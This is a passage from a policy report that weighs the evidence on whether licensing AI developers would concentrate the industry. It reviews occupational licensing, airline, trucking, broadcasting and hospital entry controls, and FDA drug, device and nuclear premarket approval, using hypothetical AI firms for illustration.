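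Hygiene was improving generally, which could have produced the same pattern without the laws. But better hygiene should also have reduced deaths from tetanus and from blood infections unrelated to childbirth, and Anderson and colleagues found no sign that these fell at the same time. They also found no fall in the number of professional midwives, although the census mostly missed untrained women who helped their neighbors give birth.

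Some of these licenses were easy to get. Mississippi judged applicants on their character, cleanliness and intelligence, with no exam, while Washington required an exam and a degree from a midwifery school. Before the laws, anyone could practice midwifery. Most studies that find no benefit examine small changes to existing rules, and a first basic requirement may well do more good than one added to many others. Even the Institute for Justice, which campaigns against licensing, lists the midwife study as a positive result in its *Appendix C*.

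Both health officials and doctors campaigned for these laws, and doctors competed with midwives for patients. The doctors blamed midwives for the infections, though studies at the time found that mothers died more often under a doctor's care than under a trained midwife's. The laws saved lives, even though doctors, like the bootleggers in Yandle's account, stood to gain from them.

### A board of competitors

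Dentists in North Carolina had much more control over their rivals than those doctors did. State law gave the regulation of dentistry to an eight-member board and reserved six of the seats for practicing dentists elected by other dentists. In about 2003, people who weren't dentists began whitening teeth for less than dentists charged. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices and seldom about harm to customers. According to the court opinion on FindLaw, eight of the ten people who served on the board during this period had earned substantial fees from whitening.

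The board put a dentist in charge of the investigation, and its one consumer member took no part. From 2006 it sent at least 47 letters ordering teeth whiteners and their suppliers to stop, often warning them that practicing dentistry without a license was a crime. It also suggested that shopping malls evict the whiteners. They left the market, although the law didn't say that whitening was dentistry and the board never proposed a formal rule, which an independent commission would have reviewed.

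The Federal Trade Commission found that the board had broken antitrust law, and cited extensive evidence that whitening by non-dentists was safe. The board claimed immunity as a state agency. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that claim by six votes to three in *North Carolina Bd. of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015). It held that a board controlled by people who work in the market it regulates is immune only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must examine the substance of a decision, have the power to veto it, and not be a competitor.

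This is about as clear as capture gets by Carpenter and Moss's standard. The safety evidence suggests that the letters went against the public interest, and the dentists' complaints about prices are good evidence of motive. Dentists made the decision themselves, so it is easy to show that the industry caused the result. The Court relied on the risk that people in the dentists' position will confuse their own interests with the public's, and didn't accuse these dentists of bad faith.

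### What carries over to AI

Licensing should discourage newcomers in AI too, because a startup that may fail has the same reason to avoid a large upfront commitment as an optician who may change careers. But the figures of 17 to 29 percent don't show how many AI developers a license would stop. They mostly reflect time that people spend in training, whereas Larkspur would have to pay for tests and stay in business while it waited for approval.

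Losing even one AI developer could also matter more than losing many opticians. If a quarter of a state's 1,000 opticians leave, customers can still choose among 750. If only five companies make frontier models and a licensing rule keeps a sixth company from entering, customers may miss out on the one competitor that would have cut prices.

Legislators can avoid North Carolina's mistake with its dental board by not letting developers run the licensing authority. Hassabis's proposed standards body most resembles that board, so a lot would depend on whether the government really reviewed the standards body's decisions.

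The evidence on benefits is the least applicable to AI. Occupational licenses mostly protect a worker's own customers, and Kleiner and Soltas assume that nobody else is hurt when they estimate the losses from licensing. They mention building work, which can injure people walking past, as a possible exception. The main fear with AI is harm to strangers. Reviews are a decent substitute for a license when bad work hurts the customer, but a terrorist who got a working recipe for a pathogen from Larkspur's model might well be a satisfied customer, so reviews might not reveal the danger. We therefore can't infer much from the weak results for plumbers and drivers about whether an AI license would prevent a catastrophe.

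The midwife laws are a closer match for AI licensing because they dealt with deadly harm in a previously unlicensed market. But midwives could learn a cheap and effective precaution, and nobody has an equally reliable one for AI. Mothers also died often enough for economists to measure the laws' effect. If an AI license requires a $10 million test, and catastrophes are rare with or without it, regulators could keep the test for decades without finding out whether it works.

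## What happened when regulators decided who could enter airlines, trucking, broadcasting and hospitals?

An AI license would apply to companies rather than to individual workers such as midwives and opticians. American regulators have previously decided which companies could enter industries including airlines, trucking, broadcasting and hospitals. In most of these industries, a newcomer had to convince officials that the public needed another company, and established companies could argue that it didn't.

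### Airlines

The U.S. Congress' *Civil Aeronautics Act* (1938) required an airline to get a certificate before carrying passengers between states. The regulator could grant one only if the airline was "fit, willing, and able" to provide the service and the "public convenience and necessity" required it. Every application went to a public hearing, and any interested person could file a protest, including an airline that already flew the route. Existing airlines could get certificates for their current routes much more easily, by proving that they had flown those routes continuously since May 1938, unless their service had been inadequate.

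Levine says in *Does Airline Regulation Benefit the Consumer?* that a lawyer for the airlines' trade association drafted this law, after the airlines had lobbied for a couple of years. Levine had worked as an attorney at the regulator, the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB). Carpenter and Moss consider the CAB the closest thing to a proven case of capture.

Sixteen "trunk" airlines received certificates for the major routes in 1938, and the CAB never let a new company join them. Ascik (1978), in *Airline Deregulation*, counted 79 applications since 1950 and no approvals. *How Airline Markets Work...Or Do They?* (Borenstein and Rose, 2008) reports that traffic grew by 14 to 16 percent a year between 1938 and 1977, so a shortage of passengers can't explain the lack of approvals. Mergers reduced the sixteen trunk airlines to eleven. The CAB did admit some smaller airlines to serve small towns, but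 it mostly kept them off the trunk airlines' routes, and by 1978 they carried less than a tenth of the traffic.

Even a trunk airline that wanted to fly another's route had to show that it wouldn't harm the airline already there. In 1958, 23 of the 100 busiest routes were effectively monopolies, and two airlines dominated another 57.

The CAB could also keep a company out without rejecting its application. In 1966 World Airways, a charter company, applied to fly coast to coast for $79. The CAB gave the application a low priority, and it lapsed under a rule that applications expired if the CAB hadn't heard them within three years. When Levine described the case in 1976, World had reapplied with a fare of $89, and the regular fare was $174.

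The CAB had no power over flights within a single state, so economists could compare its fares with those in California and Texas. Levine reports that in January 1976 a flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco cost $22.50 at the California fare and $44 at the CAB's fare. The CAB's fare between Dallas and San Antonio was $37, while Southwest Airlines charged $25, or $15 on nights and weekends.

Opponents of deregulation replied that the airlines in these states flew short, busy routes and had no duty to serve small towns, so their fares might not be possible elsewhere. The economist Theodore Keeler addressed part of this objection by estimating what it would cost to fly each of 30 major routes. According to Reason's *Trends* (1973), he found that the CAB's fares in 1968 were 20 to 95 percent above what airlines would have charged without regulation. Congress's auditor, the General Accounting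 Office (GAO), checked and extended his work in *Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible In The United States*, and estimated that fares between 1969 and 1974 were 22 to 52 percent too high on average. The lower fares would have meant fuller planes and perhaps fewer flights.

These figures exaggerate the effect of entry limits alone, because the CAB also set fares. No prominent proposal for an AI license would have the government set prices. The high fares didn't make the airlines unusually profitable. Airlines couldn't compete on price, so they added flights, and by the early 1970s the average plane was less than half full. On the California routes, planes had been more than 71 percent full in the early 1960s. Passengers therefore lost much more than the airlines gained.

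Congress voted in 1978 to phase out controls on airline fares and entry. Many new airlines started, and most eventually failed. The effect on fares is harder to measure than supporters of deregulation often suggest. After inflation, the average price of flying a mile fell by 2.2 percent a year in the following decade, but it had fallen by 2.1 percent a year in the decade before.

Borenstein and Rose tried a better comparison, between actual fares and those given by the formula the CAB used just before deregulation. The government still updates that formula for changes in cost. Fares in 2007 were about 29 percent below the formula's, which would mean passengers saved about $30 billion that year. However, the formula assumes that planes are 55 percent full, and in 2007 they were 80 percent full. Adjusting for this could reduce the savings by 84 percent. That adjustment is probably too large,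 because price competition is one reason planes are fuller.

The industry also became concentrated again. In 1974, eleven trunk airlines carried nearly 90 percent of domestic traffic. Critics of the industry say that four airlines, American, Delta, United and Southwest, now control 80 percent. ITIF, a think tank that defends the industry's mergers, responds in *Comments to the Departments of Justice and Transportation Regarding Competition* (2025) that competition on individual routes has increased. Competition on routes is the better measure for passengers, who can only choose among airlines that fly where they are going. But Borenstein and Rose found that fares remained higher on concentrated routes and at airports dominated by one airline. They also think that frequent-flyer programs protect large airlines from new competitors. Ending licensing removes one barrier to entry, but the others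 may be enough to keep an industry concentrated.

### Trucking

The Motor Carrier Act of 1935 gave the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which already regulated the railroads, similar control over trucking. According to *Regulatory Reform and the Trucking Industry* (Breen, 1982), an applicant to the ICC had to prove that its new service would meet a public need, that existing service was inadequate, and that existing carriers wouldn't be harmed. Any interested party could protest the application.

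The last condition is nearly impossible for a good competitor to meet, because a new trucking company that offers lower prices or faster delivery will take customers from somebody. According to Moore's *Trucking Deregulation*, new authority was almost impossible to get between 1940 and 1980 if anyone objected. Even when nobody offered the service, the ICC would turn the newcomer down if a trucker with a certificate said it would like to provide it.

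Objections from trucking companies could put an applicant through days of hearings and then a court case, which might have led less determined applicants to give up. In one case, described in a court opinion by Judge Spottswood Robinson, Anthony Ayala applied to carry certain goods among four northwestern states. Fifteen trucking companies opposed him, and the hearings took five days. Ayala won, but one of the fifteen went to court, and he had to win again there.

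The ICC defended its record by noting that it approved more than 80 percent of applications. Kafoglis, in *A Paradox of Regulated Trucking*, explains that this figure is misleading because many of the approvals were very narrow, such as permission to serve one new factory, and established truckers hadn't contested them. Lawyers probably advised anyone planning to compete directly not to apply. An AI licensing authority could likewise approve almost every application because the companies most likely to be refused had decided not to apply.

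Truckers could buy and sell certificates, and the prices provide an unusually direct measure of rent, the extra income that comes from restricted entry. Kafoglis imagines a trucker with $80,000 of equipment who would be content with a 10 percent return. If regulated prices give her 12 percent, she earns an extra $1,600 a year. A buyer who also wants a 10 percent return would pay

$1,600 ÷ 0.10 = $16,000

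for her certificate. If anyone could get a certificate for the cost of filling in a form, it would be worth almost nothing.

Certificates were valuable. The ICC released data on 43 certificates that truckers sold between 1967 and 1971. The sellers had bought them for $776,800, held them for about ten years on average, and sold them for $3,844,100. Truckers without a certificate could work under somebody else's, but the GAO found that the holder often kept 25 to 35 percent of the revenue.

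Part of these payments wasn't rent. The certificate holder may have provided services in return for its share, and some buyers wanted a certificate because it let them use a more direct route. But investors also saw regulation as valuable to trucking companies. Rose (1985) studied how share prices responded to news about deregulation and found that the companies' expected profits fell by an amount equal to 8 to 19 percent of their total value.

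Regulation made trucking more expensive for customers. Moore reports that truckers charged nearly 50 percent more to carry cooked poultry, which the ICC regulated, than fresh poultry, which it didn't.

The Motor Carrier Act of 1980 kept the certificate requirement for trucking companies but shifted part of the burden of proof to objectors. An applicant still had to be fit and show that its service would be useful. Objectors then had to prove that the service was inconsistent with the public convenience and necessity, and an existing carrier's loss of revenue was no longer enough. A company could protest only if it had permission to carry the same kind of traffic and had tried to get that traffic.

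By 1990 there were more than 40,000 licensed trucking companies, over twice as many as in 1980, and the price of a certificate had dropped to nearly zero. Full-truckload prices fell by about 25 percent after inflation between 1977 and 1982. The recession probably caused some of that drop, but recessions don't usually bring thousands of new companies into an industry. The ICC's commissioners also favored competition by then, so we can't attribute the whole change to the wording of the law.

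### Broadcasting

Regulators had a better reason to restrict entry in broadcasting, since two stations using the same frequency in the same place interfere with each other. When several companies wanted one channel, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) held a comparative hearing to decide which of them would serve the public best. The applicants could attack each other's plans. One contest over a television channel in Orlando, Florida, began with hearings in 1954 and was still in court more than a dozen years later.

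The FCC's criteria were also questionable. The FCC said it based one of them on the presumption that a station would provide better service if its owners helped run it day to day. A federal appeals court rejected that criterion as arbitrary in 1993.

An existing broadcaster had less power to stop a newcomer than an existing trucking company did. In *FCC v. Sanders Brothers Radio Station*, the Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that financial harm to an existing station was not in itself a reason to refuse a license. The station could still appeal the competitor's license, which at least let it cause delay.

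The FCC also protected local stations from cable television, although cable companies send their signals by wire and don't need a broadcast channel. In 1966 it stopped cable companies in the 100 largest television markets from carrying programs from distant stations, unless they showed at a hearing that this would serve the public interest. The FCC worried that local stations would lose viewers and that weaker ones might close. It relaxed the rules in 1972 and repealed most of what remained in 1980. The share of American homes with televisions that had cable rose from about a fifth in 1980 to more than half in 1990, though new satellite channels were a large part of the reason.

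In 1993, Congress allowed the FCC to auction some licenses and expected to raise more than $10 billion, according to the U.S. Congress' *FCC Implementation of Spectrum Auctions* (1994). A 1997 law ended comparative hearings for new commercial stations, except for some pending cases, as the FCC explains. In an auction, companies pay the public for the economic rent they expect to earn, and officials don't have to guess which one will be the best broadcaster. But an auction favors applicants with money, and it doesn't create more channels.

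Broadcasting is a poor model for AI because licensing one developer to release a model doesn't prevent another from releasing its own. Officials would have to choose between developers only if the government decided to limit their number.

### Hospitals

Certificate-of-need laws require hospitals and other healthcare providers to prove to a state board that a new facility or service is necessary. The laws are meant to hold down costs by preventing hospitals from building more than patients need and charging patients and insurers for the excess. Conover and Bailey (2020), in *Certificate of need laws*, counted 35 states with such laws. In many of these states, existing hospitals can oppose an application or appeal an approval.

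That idea is plausible, because insured patients give little thought to prices and extra hospitals may not make care cheaper. But Conover and Bailey reviewed 90 articles on the laws and found mixed results. On average, the laws seemed to raise health spending and deaths among older people, but reduce deaths from heart surgery. They estimated that the laws' costs somewhat exceeded their benefits.

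Certificate-of-need laws seem to limit supply. *Cross Border Effects of State Health Technology Regulation* compared counties along state borders where only one of the two states had such a law, and found 6.4 fewer MRI scanners per million people in the counties with the law. As with opticians, a comparison across a border may exaggerate the effect of a national law. The Mercatus Center, a research center critical of these laws, summarizes studies that link them to fewer hospitals, dialysis clinics and hospices.

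Studies of deaths disagree with one another:

| Study | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chiu | Counties near state borders, 1968 to 1982 | 6 to 10 percent more heart attack deaths three years after a law |
| Mercatus Center | Hospital patients in states with and without a law | Death rates 2.5 to 5 percent higher with a law, for pneumonia, heart failure and heart attack |
| *The Effect of Certificate of Need Laws on All‐Cause Mortality* | US counties, 1992 to 2011 | No statistically significant effect on total deaths |
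| Cantor and colleagues | States that repealed a law and states that didn't, 1979 to 2004 | Fewer cancer deaths soon after repeal, but no change in heart disease deaths or total deaths |

Chiu's (2021) result in *The impact of certificate of need laws on heart attack mortality* is fairly convincing because it comes from comparing neighboring counties, as Blair and Chung did for occupational licenses. According to the abstract, reproduced by Healthcare Economist, the laws may discourage hospitals from investing. The Mercatus Center's *Certificate-of-Need Laws and Hospital Quality* makes a weaker comparison, between states with and without the laws, which can differ in many other ways.

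*The Effect of Certificate of Need Laws on All‐Cause Mortality* (2016) and *The Relationship Between Certificate of Need Laws and Mortality* (Cantor, Horwitz and colleagues, 2025) found no effect on total deaths. That doesn't rule out more deaths from a particular disease, since a rise in heart attack deaths could be too small to notice in the total. But heart disease deaths didn't change after repeal either, which is harder to reconcile with Chiu's result. One possible explanation is that the laws stop hospitals from building units, and hospitals are slow to build them after repeal.

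The lower number of deaths from heart surgery is the best evidence for certificate-of-need laws. If a law prevents five hospitals from each opening a small heart surgery unit, surgeons at the one existing unit will get more practice, so restricting entry can make a service safer. But this depends on the kind of care. Fayissa, Alsaif and colleagues (2020) found in *Certificate-Of-Need Regulation and Healthcare Service Quality* that nursing homes in states with the laws scored 18 to 24 percent lower on health inspections.

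The evidence that certificate-of-need laws reduce access is stronger than the evidence that they increase or reduce deaths. There is little evidence that they hold down spending, which was their purpose.

### How two protected industries lost

Stigler's theory suggests that airlines and truckers should have been able to keep their protection. In 1976 Levine wanted to deregulate the airlines but predicted that it wouldn't happen, because the airlines, the aircraft makers and the regulators all liked the system and passengers weren't organized. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978.

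Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings in 1975 that publicized the cost of regulation, and inflation made politicians more interested in lower prices. Presidents Gerald Ford and Jimmy Carter appointed people to the CAB who wanted more competition and began to loosen its rules before Congress acted. The airlines had opposed deregulation, but then they split over it. Borenstein and Rose don't think any of this fully explains why deregulation happened when it did.

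Trucking companies had more to lose because their certificates were valuable, and they fought deregulation alongside the Teamsters, the drivers' union. Their opponents included the businesses that paid to ship goods, which were much better organized than airline passengers. The ICC had also begun to ease entry on its own. According to the Cato Institute, the chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee warned in 1979 that Congress was "mad as hell" about this, but Congress passed a moderate version of the reform the following year.

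So capture isn't always permanent, and an industry can lose even when it has a lot of money at stake. But a startup with enough money for two years can't wait decades for reform. The airline rules had lasted 40 years and the trucking rules 45, and most states still had certificate-of-need laws in 2020.

Reformers also had good evidence from California and Texas, where they could see what airlines charged without CAB regulation. A national AI license would leave no unlicensed state for comparison. Other countries might provide one, but they differ from the United States in many more ways than Texas differs from other states.

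### Asking about need and asking about safety

The airline, trucking and hospital laws shared two faults. They made newcomers prove that the market needed them, and they let established companies argue that it didn't. Established companies will nearly always object, because any successful newcomer will take some of their customers, and they know the market well enough to make a case. Officials who want a stable industry may then refuse a competent company.

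A safety license depends on whether the applicant's product or work is dangerous. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, pilots and mechanics regardless of how many airlines already fly a route. The GAO noted that the FAA's requirements applied to airlines whether or not the CAB regulated them. The cheap airlines of California and Texas therefore had to meet those requirements, and they still charged much less than the CAB's fares. When Congress ended the CAB's control over entry, it left the FAA's safety rules in place.

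Airlines still need an economic license. *49 U.S.C. § 41102* keeps its old name, a certificate of public convenience and necessity, and requires the applicant to be fit, willing and able. But since deregulation, a new domestic airline has not had to show that travelers need it.

The main proposals for licensing AI resemble the FAA's rules much more than the CAB's. Altman's 2023 proposal, the Blumenthal-Hawley framework and Amodei's 2026 plan all rely on tests or audits of a developer's models and conduct. None of them requires Larkspur to prove that customers need another model, or gives Brightwater a special right to object. So it would be a mistake to predict the effects of an AI license from the CAB's record of approving none of 79 applications.

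Still, a safety license can turn into a need test. Marcus wanted developers to show that a product's benefits outweigh its harms. Larkspur's model might have large benefits if officials compare it with a world without AI. But if they compare it with the models Brightwater already sells, Larkspur has to prove that its model adds something, which is close to the test truckers had to pass.

Safety concerns can also lead to need tests. According to *Hudson Transit Lines Inc v. United States Interstate Commerce Commission*, a court decision about bus companies, falling prices before the 1935 act had led many carriers to lower their safety standards. Congress responded by letting the ICC control the number of carriers. People who worry about an AI race similarly argue that competition pushes developers to release models before testing them properly.

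The airlines provide some evidence against limiting competition for the sake of safety. The GAO cited studies that found no correlation between airlines' profits and their rates of fatal accidents. But the pressure to cut corners could well be more dangerous in AI, because a developer might skip a test for years before anything went wrong, while an airline that skimps on maintenance risks losing a plane and many of its customers. Even so, officials could enforce the same safety tests on every developer without deciding how many developers there should be.

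Established developers could also use a safety process to delay a rival without mentioning the market. If Brightwater may submit evidence about Larkspur's model, it can claim that the tests were inadequate and ask for more. Sometimes it will be right, and its engineers may know better than anyone else what to look for. The 1980 trucking law suggests one remedy, in which regulators make the objector prove its case and disregard any business it would lose.

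A license that covers only safety can still be too expensive for a small company. New airlines entered the market easily after 1978, but this is only partly reassuring, because most airlines buy their aircraft from manufacturers that have already paid to have the designs certified. A company that develops AI models is more like an aircraft maker. Boeing and Airbus build nearly all of the world's large airliners. The main reason is probably the enormous cost of designing one, but certification adds to that cost.

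## Has premarket approval concentrated the drug, device and nuclear industries?

Like aircraft makers, makers of drugs, medical devices and nuclear reactors need a regulator's approval before they can sell a product, which makes them the closest comparison for most AI licensing proposals. Stricter drug approval in the 1960s shifted innovation toward the largest American companies, although small companies now discover most new drugs. Device rules clearly discourage newcomers. Nuclear licensing is slow and expensive, but construction costs and weak demand have probably done more to keep reactors from being built.

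### How a drug wins approval

A company tests a new drug on animals and then asks the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to test it on people. Phase I trials look for toxic effects, usually in healthy volunteers. Phase II and III trials test whether the drug is safe and works in patients. The company then submits its evidence to the FDA for a decision. According to ITIF's *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025), discovery and animal testing can take six years, the trials nine, and the FDA's review more than one. Most of the cost of approval therefore comes from the experiments rather than the decision, as Carpenter and Ezell (2024) note in *An FDA for AI?*.

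Congress built the drug approval system in stages. From 1906, the government could remove dangerous drugs from the market but couldn't stop a company from launching one. In 1937 a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress required a safety review before sale. If the FDA didn't object within 60 days, the company could sell the drug.

The 1962 amendments ended this automatic approval. They also made companies prove that a drug worked, and gave the FDA power over human trials and advertising claims, as Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas explain in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*.

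### Did the 1962 law reduce the number of new drugs?

Companies introduced 233 new drugs in the United States from 1957 to 1961, but only 76 from 1967 to 1971. Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 drug amendments had cut the number of new drugs from 41 a year to 16. He found little evidence that the missing drugs were mostly useless. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) reports his conclusion that the amendments cost patients about as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on prescriptions.

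Peltzman estimated how the number of new drugs had followed demand between 1948 and 1962, and used that pattern to predict how many would have appeared without the law. He attributed the whole gap between the predicted and actual numbers to the law. Grabowski and colleagues pointed out that other things had also changed. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, had made companies and doctors more cautious. Safety testing had become more sophisticated and expensive, and researchers might already have made the easiest discoveries.

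Britain offered a better comparison because it had experienced the thalidomide disaster and had access to the same science, but didn't require proof that a drug worked until 1971. The research cost of each new drug rose in both countries, but more in the United States. Grabowski and Vernon report in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* that stricter regulation by itself roughly doubled the American cost.

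That estimate is probably too low. Britain tightened its own safety rules in 1963, and British companies developed many drugs with American buyers in mind, so American rules raised their costs too. Peltzman probably attributed too much of the decline to the law, but the law does seem to have been a major cause.

### Large and small drug companies

Grabowski and Vernon also looked at which companies the new drugs came from. They measured each drug's success by its sales in its first three years.

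| | 1957–61 | 1962–66 | 1967–71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs | 233 | 93 | 76 |
| Companies with at least one new drug | 51 | 34 | 23 |
| Share of new-drug sales going to the four leading innovators | 46.2% | 54.6% | 61.0% |
| Share of new-drug sales going to the four largest drug companies | 24.0% | 25.0% | 48.7% |
| Those four companies' share of all drug sales | 26.5% | 24.0% | 26.1% |

Part of the fall from 51 companies to 23 is to be expected, because fewer drugs will usually come from fewer companies. The sales shares in the last two rows are more informative. The four largest companies doubled their share of new-drug sales, so innovation became much more concentrated, but their share of all drug sales had hardly changed by 1971. The final period had only 76 drugs, so a few bestsellers could have had a large effect on the figures.

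Large companies could offset some of the burden of FDA approval by launching drugs abroad first, earning money and gaining experience with them while they waited. In the early 1960s, about a tenth of the drugs discovered in America and sold in Britain reached Britain before the United States. By 1972–74, the share was nearly two thirds. A company with no foreign business could license its drug to another company, but it had to find a partner and share the proceeds.

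*Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas, 1990) again used Britain as a comparison and grouped American companies by research spending. FDA regulation devastated the research productivity of the smaller companies. The largest companies became only slightly less productive, and they apparently gained overall because weaker competition increased their sales. This is close to what the theory of raising rivals' costs predicts, though a company can profit from such a rule without asking for it.

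### Shorter waits without capture

Drug companies also benefit from being early. *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (Carpenter, Moffitt and colleagues, 2010) studied 1,080 drugs submitted between 1950 and 2006 that the FDA eventually approved. A new drug waited longer for approval when more drugs for the same disease had come before it. Being one standard deviation later in the order of entry, measured on a logarithmic scale, added 3.6 months to the expected wait.

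The pattern depended heavily on the disease and hardly at all on the company. This points to pressure from patients rather than to capture, in which the companies already selling a treatment would have persuaded the FDA to delay their competitors. When a disease has no treatment, patients and their doctors demand one urgently. Once they have a drug, they push less hard for the next, even if it is better.

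Large companies also get faster decisions from the FDA. *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, which examined 766 drugs submitted from 1979 to 2000, attributes this mainly to large companies more often being early entrants and to the FDA's greater familiarity with them, since they have submitted more drugs before. Mergers strengthen this familiarity.

Regulators' mistakes may also affect small and large companies differently. Carpenter and Ting's *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* uses a theoretical model to show that when testing is short, a regulator is more likely to reject good products from small companies and approve bad ones from large companies. Long testing reverses this. Developers usually test AI models for weeks or months, not years, so the result for short testing may apply to AI, although the paper doesn't specify how many weeks count as short.

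These advantages would be hard to remove from an AI license. An authority could be free of industry influence and still give Brightwater a quick decision because it has reviewed ten of Brightwater's models and none of Larkspur's. Rules against lobbying would not remove that advantage. Public pressure might also work differently than it does for drugs, because few people would campaign for a sixth frontier model. Larkspur might therefore be in the position of a late drug from the start.

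### Small companies discover, large companies sell

The drug industry still has many small companies, which suggests that approval costs don't always drive them out. Companies that IQVIA, a health data company, classes as "emerging" discovered 65 percent of the new drugs launched worldwide from 2020 to 2024, up from 43.5 percent in 2005–2009. Without drugs launched only in China, the recent figure is 58 percent. The number of new drugs has also recovered. The FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* counts 46 in 2025, not far below the annual total at the end of the 1950s, though the definitions differ somewhat and companies now spend far more on research.

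Small companies manage this partly because they don't have to bring a drug to market themselves. Suppose Larkspur made drugs and had a promising molecule that needed $500 million of trials. It could run a small trial and then sell the molecule to Brightwater, which can pay for the rest. Its patent would let it show Brightwater the science without losing control of it, and trial results in a form the FDA accepts would help Brightwater judge what it was buying.

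In the past, small companies sold or licensed most of their drugs before launch. More of them now launch their drugs themselves, according to IQVIA's *Emerging and Established Biopharma Renegotiate the Value of Clinical Innovation* (2019). Small companies both discovered and launched 42 percent of the new drugs of 2018, up from 26 percent in 2017.

So expensive approval doesn't have to stop small companies from inventing things if they can raise money or find a buyer. But a sale to Brightwater doesn't preserve competition, even though it preserves the invention. An AI developer would also find it harder to sell an idea before launch than a drug company would. A patent protects a particular molecule well, but a large developer that learned how Larkspur trained its model could probably use a slightly different version of the idea.

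The loss of one competitor can make a generic drug much more expensive. A generic is a copy of a drug whose patent has expired, and its maker needs FDA approval but doesn't have to repeat the original trials. In 2015 the median approval took 42 months, although the law allows only 180 days. Mulligan cites an FDA analysis in which a generic sold for 6 percent less than the brand-name drug when it was the only generic on the market, 48 percent less when there were two, and 56 percent less when there were three. If the brand-name drug costs $100, the second generic reduces the price of a copy from $94 to $52.

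Popular drugs attract more copies, so competition may not explain the whole difference. But when the FDA went from approving 54 generics a month to 73 after 2017, retail drug prices fell 1.5 percent relative to other prices over two years, after rising 3.7 percent over the previous two. Other changes, such as falling enrollment in the Medicaid insurance program, may also have contributed to the fall in prices.

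### Medical devices

The FDA divides devices into three classes by risk. Makers of Class I devices, such as ventilator tubing, generally only have to register. Class II devices usually have to be substantially equivalent to something already on sale, and Class III devices generally need clinical evidence. Rogers cites a survey of 204 mostly young companies in which the Class II process cost an average of $24 million and delayed sales by ten months. The average cost for Class III devices was $75 million.

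Premarket approval puts the first company to develop a new kind of medical device at a disadvantage. *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that the first device of a new kind spent 7.2 months, or 34 percent, longer in approval than those that followed. That delay adds at least 7 percent to the cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. It had little to do with how novel the technology was, and it became shorter once the FDA published guidelines for that kind of device. The FDA apparently needs time to decide what evidence to ask for, and the first company bears the cost of the delay. This may be why small companies are less likely to go first.

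In return for going first, a company often gets years without a direct competitor. Rathi and colleagues (2023) found that only about two fifths of companies with a first-of-its-kind treatment device later faced one, typically a little more than two years after approval. Patents and small markets, rather than regulation, could account for much of this.

Rogers provides the best evidence on entry by comparing kinds of device that the FDA moved to a lower class with similar kinds that it did not move. After a move from Class III to Class II, patent applications and new devices both more than doubled. The number of new companies rose by 600 percent from a low base, going from one to seven every ten years for each kind of device.

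Companies with the least FDA experience increased their submissions by about 850 percent, and those with the most by about 50 percent. Established companies still accounted for much of the growth. Fiedler's *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"* summarizes an earlier version of the study, in which newcomers accounted for only about 30 percent of the additional devices.

More companies didn't always mean lower prices. Medical procedures using the devices cost about the same after a move from Class III to Class II. They became 32 percent cheaper after a move from Class II to Class I, which mostly involved simpler, more interchangeable products. The estimated drop was closer to 14 percent when Rogers used human experts instead of an AI model to match devices to procedures.

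More surprisingly, serious injuries fell after devices moved to Class I. Rogers thinks this is because the move left companies more exposed to lawsuits. While a device was in Class II, its maker could often defend itself in court by arguing that it had complied with federal rules, but it lost that defense after the move. Large companies improved most, which is consistent with this explanation because a small company can escape a large judgment by going bankrupt. Safety didn't improve in 2015, when the FDA loosened the rules for devices whose makers had already lost that defense.

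For moves from Class III to Class II, the estimates are too imprecise to rule out an increase in injuries, and Rogers's preferred estimate suggests that hospitalizations may have risen. Rogers also estimates that moving a device out of Class III makes it less safe until that kind of device is about 30 years old, or 63 years old for moves out of Class II. This is a good argument for relaxing approval as regulators come to understand a technology, but it gives very little support for skipping approval of frontier models, whose developers replace them within months or a few years and often don't know what the next one will be able to do.

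There is less evidence on the effects of tightening device rules. The European Union has tightened its rules, but according to *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, until 2026 the claim that this reduced innovation rested largely on companies' self-reports.

### Nuclear reactors

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must approve a reactor before anyone can build or run it. A designer can ask the NRC to certify a standard design, and a power company can then apply for a license to build and operate it at a particular site. The NRC charges applicants a standard rate of roughly $300 an hour for its staff's time, so a review that took 200,000 hours would cost about $60 million.

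NuScale, a startup from Oregon, applied at the end of 2016 to certify a small reactor. The application was about 12,000 pages long, and the company said it had spent more than $500 million preparing it. Some of that money paid for engineering that a careful designer would have done anyway. The NRC certified the design in January 2023. By then NuScale wanted to sell a more powerful version, which needed its own approval and got it in May 2025. An AI developer that improved its models every few months would find such a system unworkable unless the regulator allowed most updates without a new review.

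NuScale's first American project failed for another reason. A group of Utah towns and utilities planned to buy its reactors, but the expected price of the electricity rose from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour and too few customers signed up. The group canceled the project in November 2023, ten months after the NRC certified the design.

Similarly, the NRC granted licenses for 14 new large reactors from 2012 to 2018, but power companies have finished only two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Vogtle's owners waited about four years for the license. Construction finished about seven years late and cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. The owners of two reactors in South Carolina abandoned them in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. Most of the other license holders never started building, because natural gas was cheap and demand for electricity was barely growing. If licensing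 had been the main obstacle, companies that already had licenses would have built more reactors.

Some construction costs come from regulation, though. Reactor parts have to meet special quality standards, and builders may need the NRC's permission to change an approved design during construction. Some of Vogtle's extra cost was therefore regulatory, but it is hard to say how much.

It is also hard to tell whether licensing concentrated the nuclear industry. Four companies supplied nearly all of America's large reactors, and utilities then ordered almost none for about thirty years. With so few orders, some suppliers would have left under any rules. Every commercial reactor in the country has needed a license, so unlike with drugs, there is no earlier period without licensing to use as a comparison.

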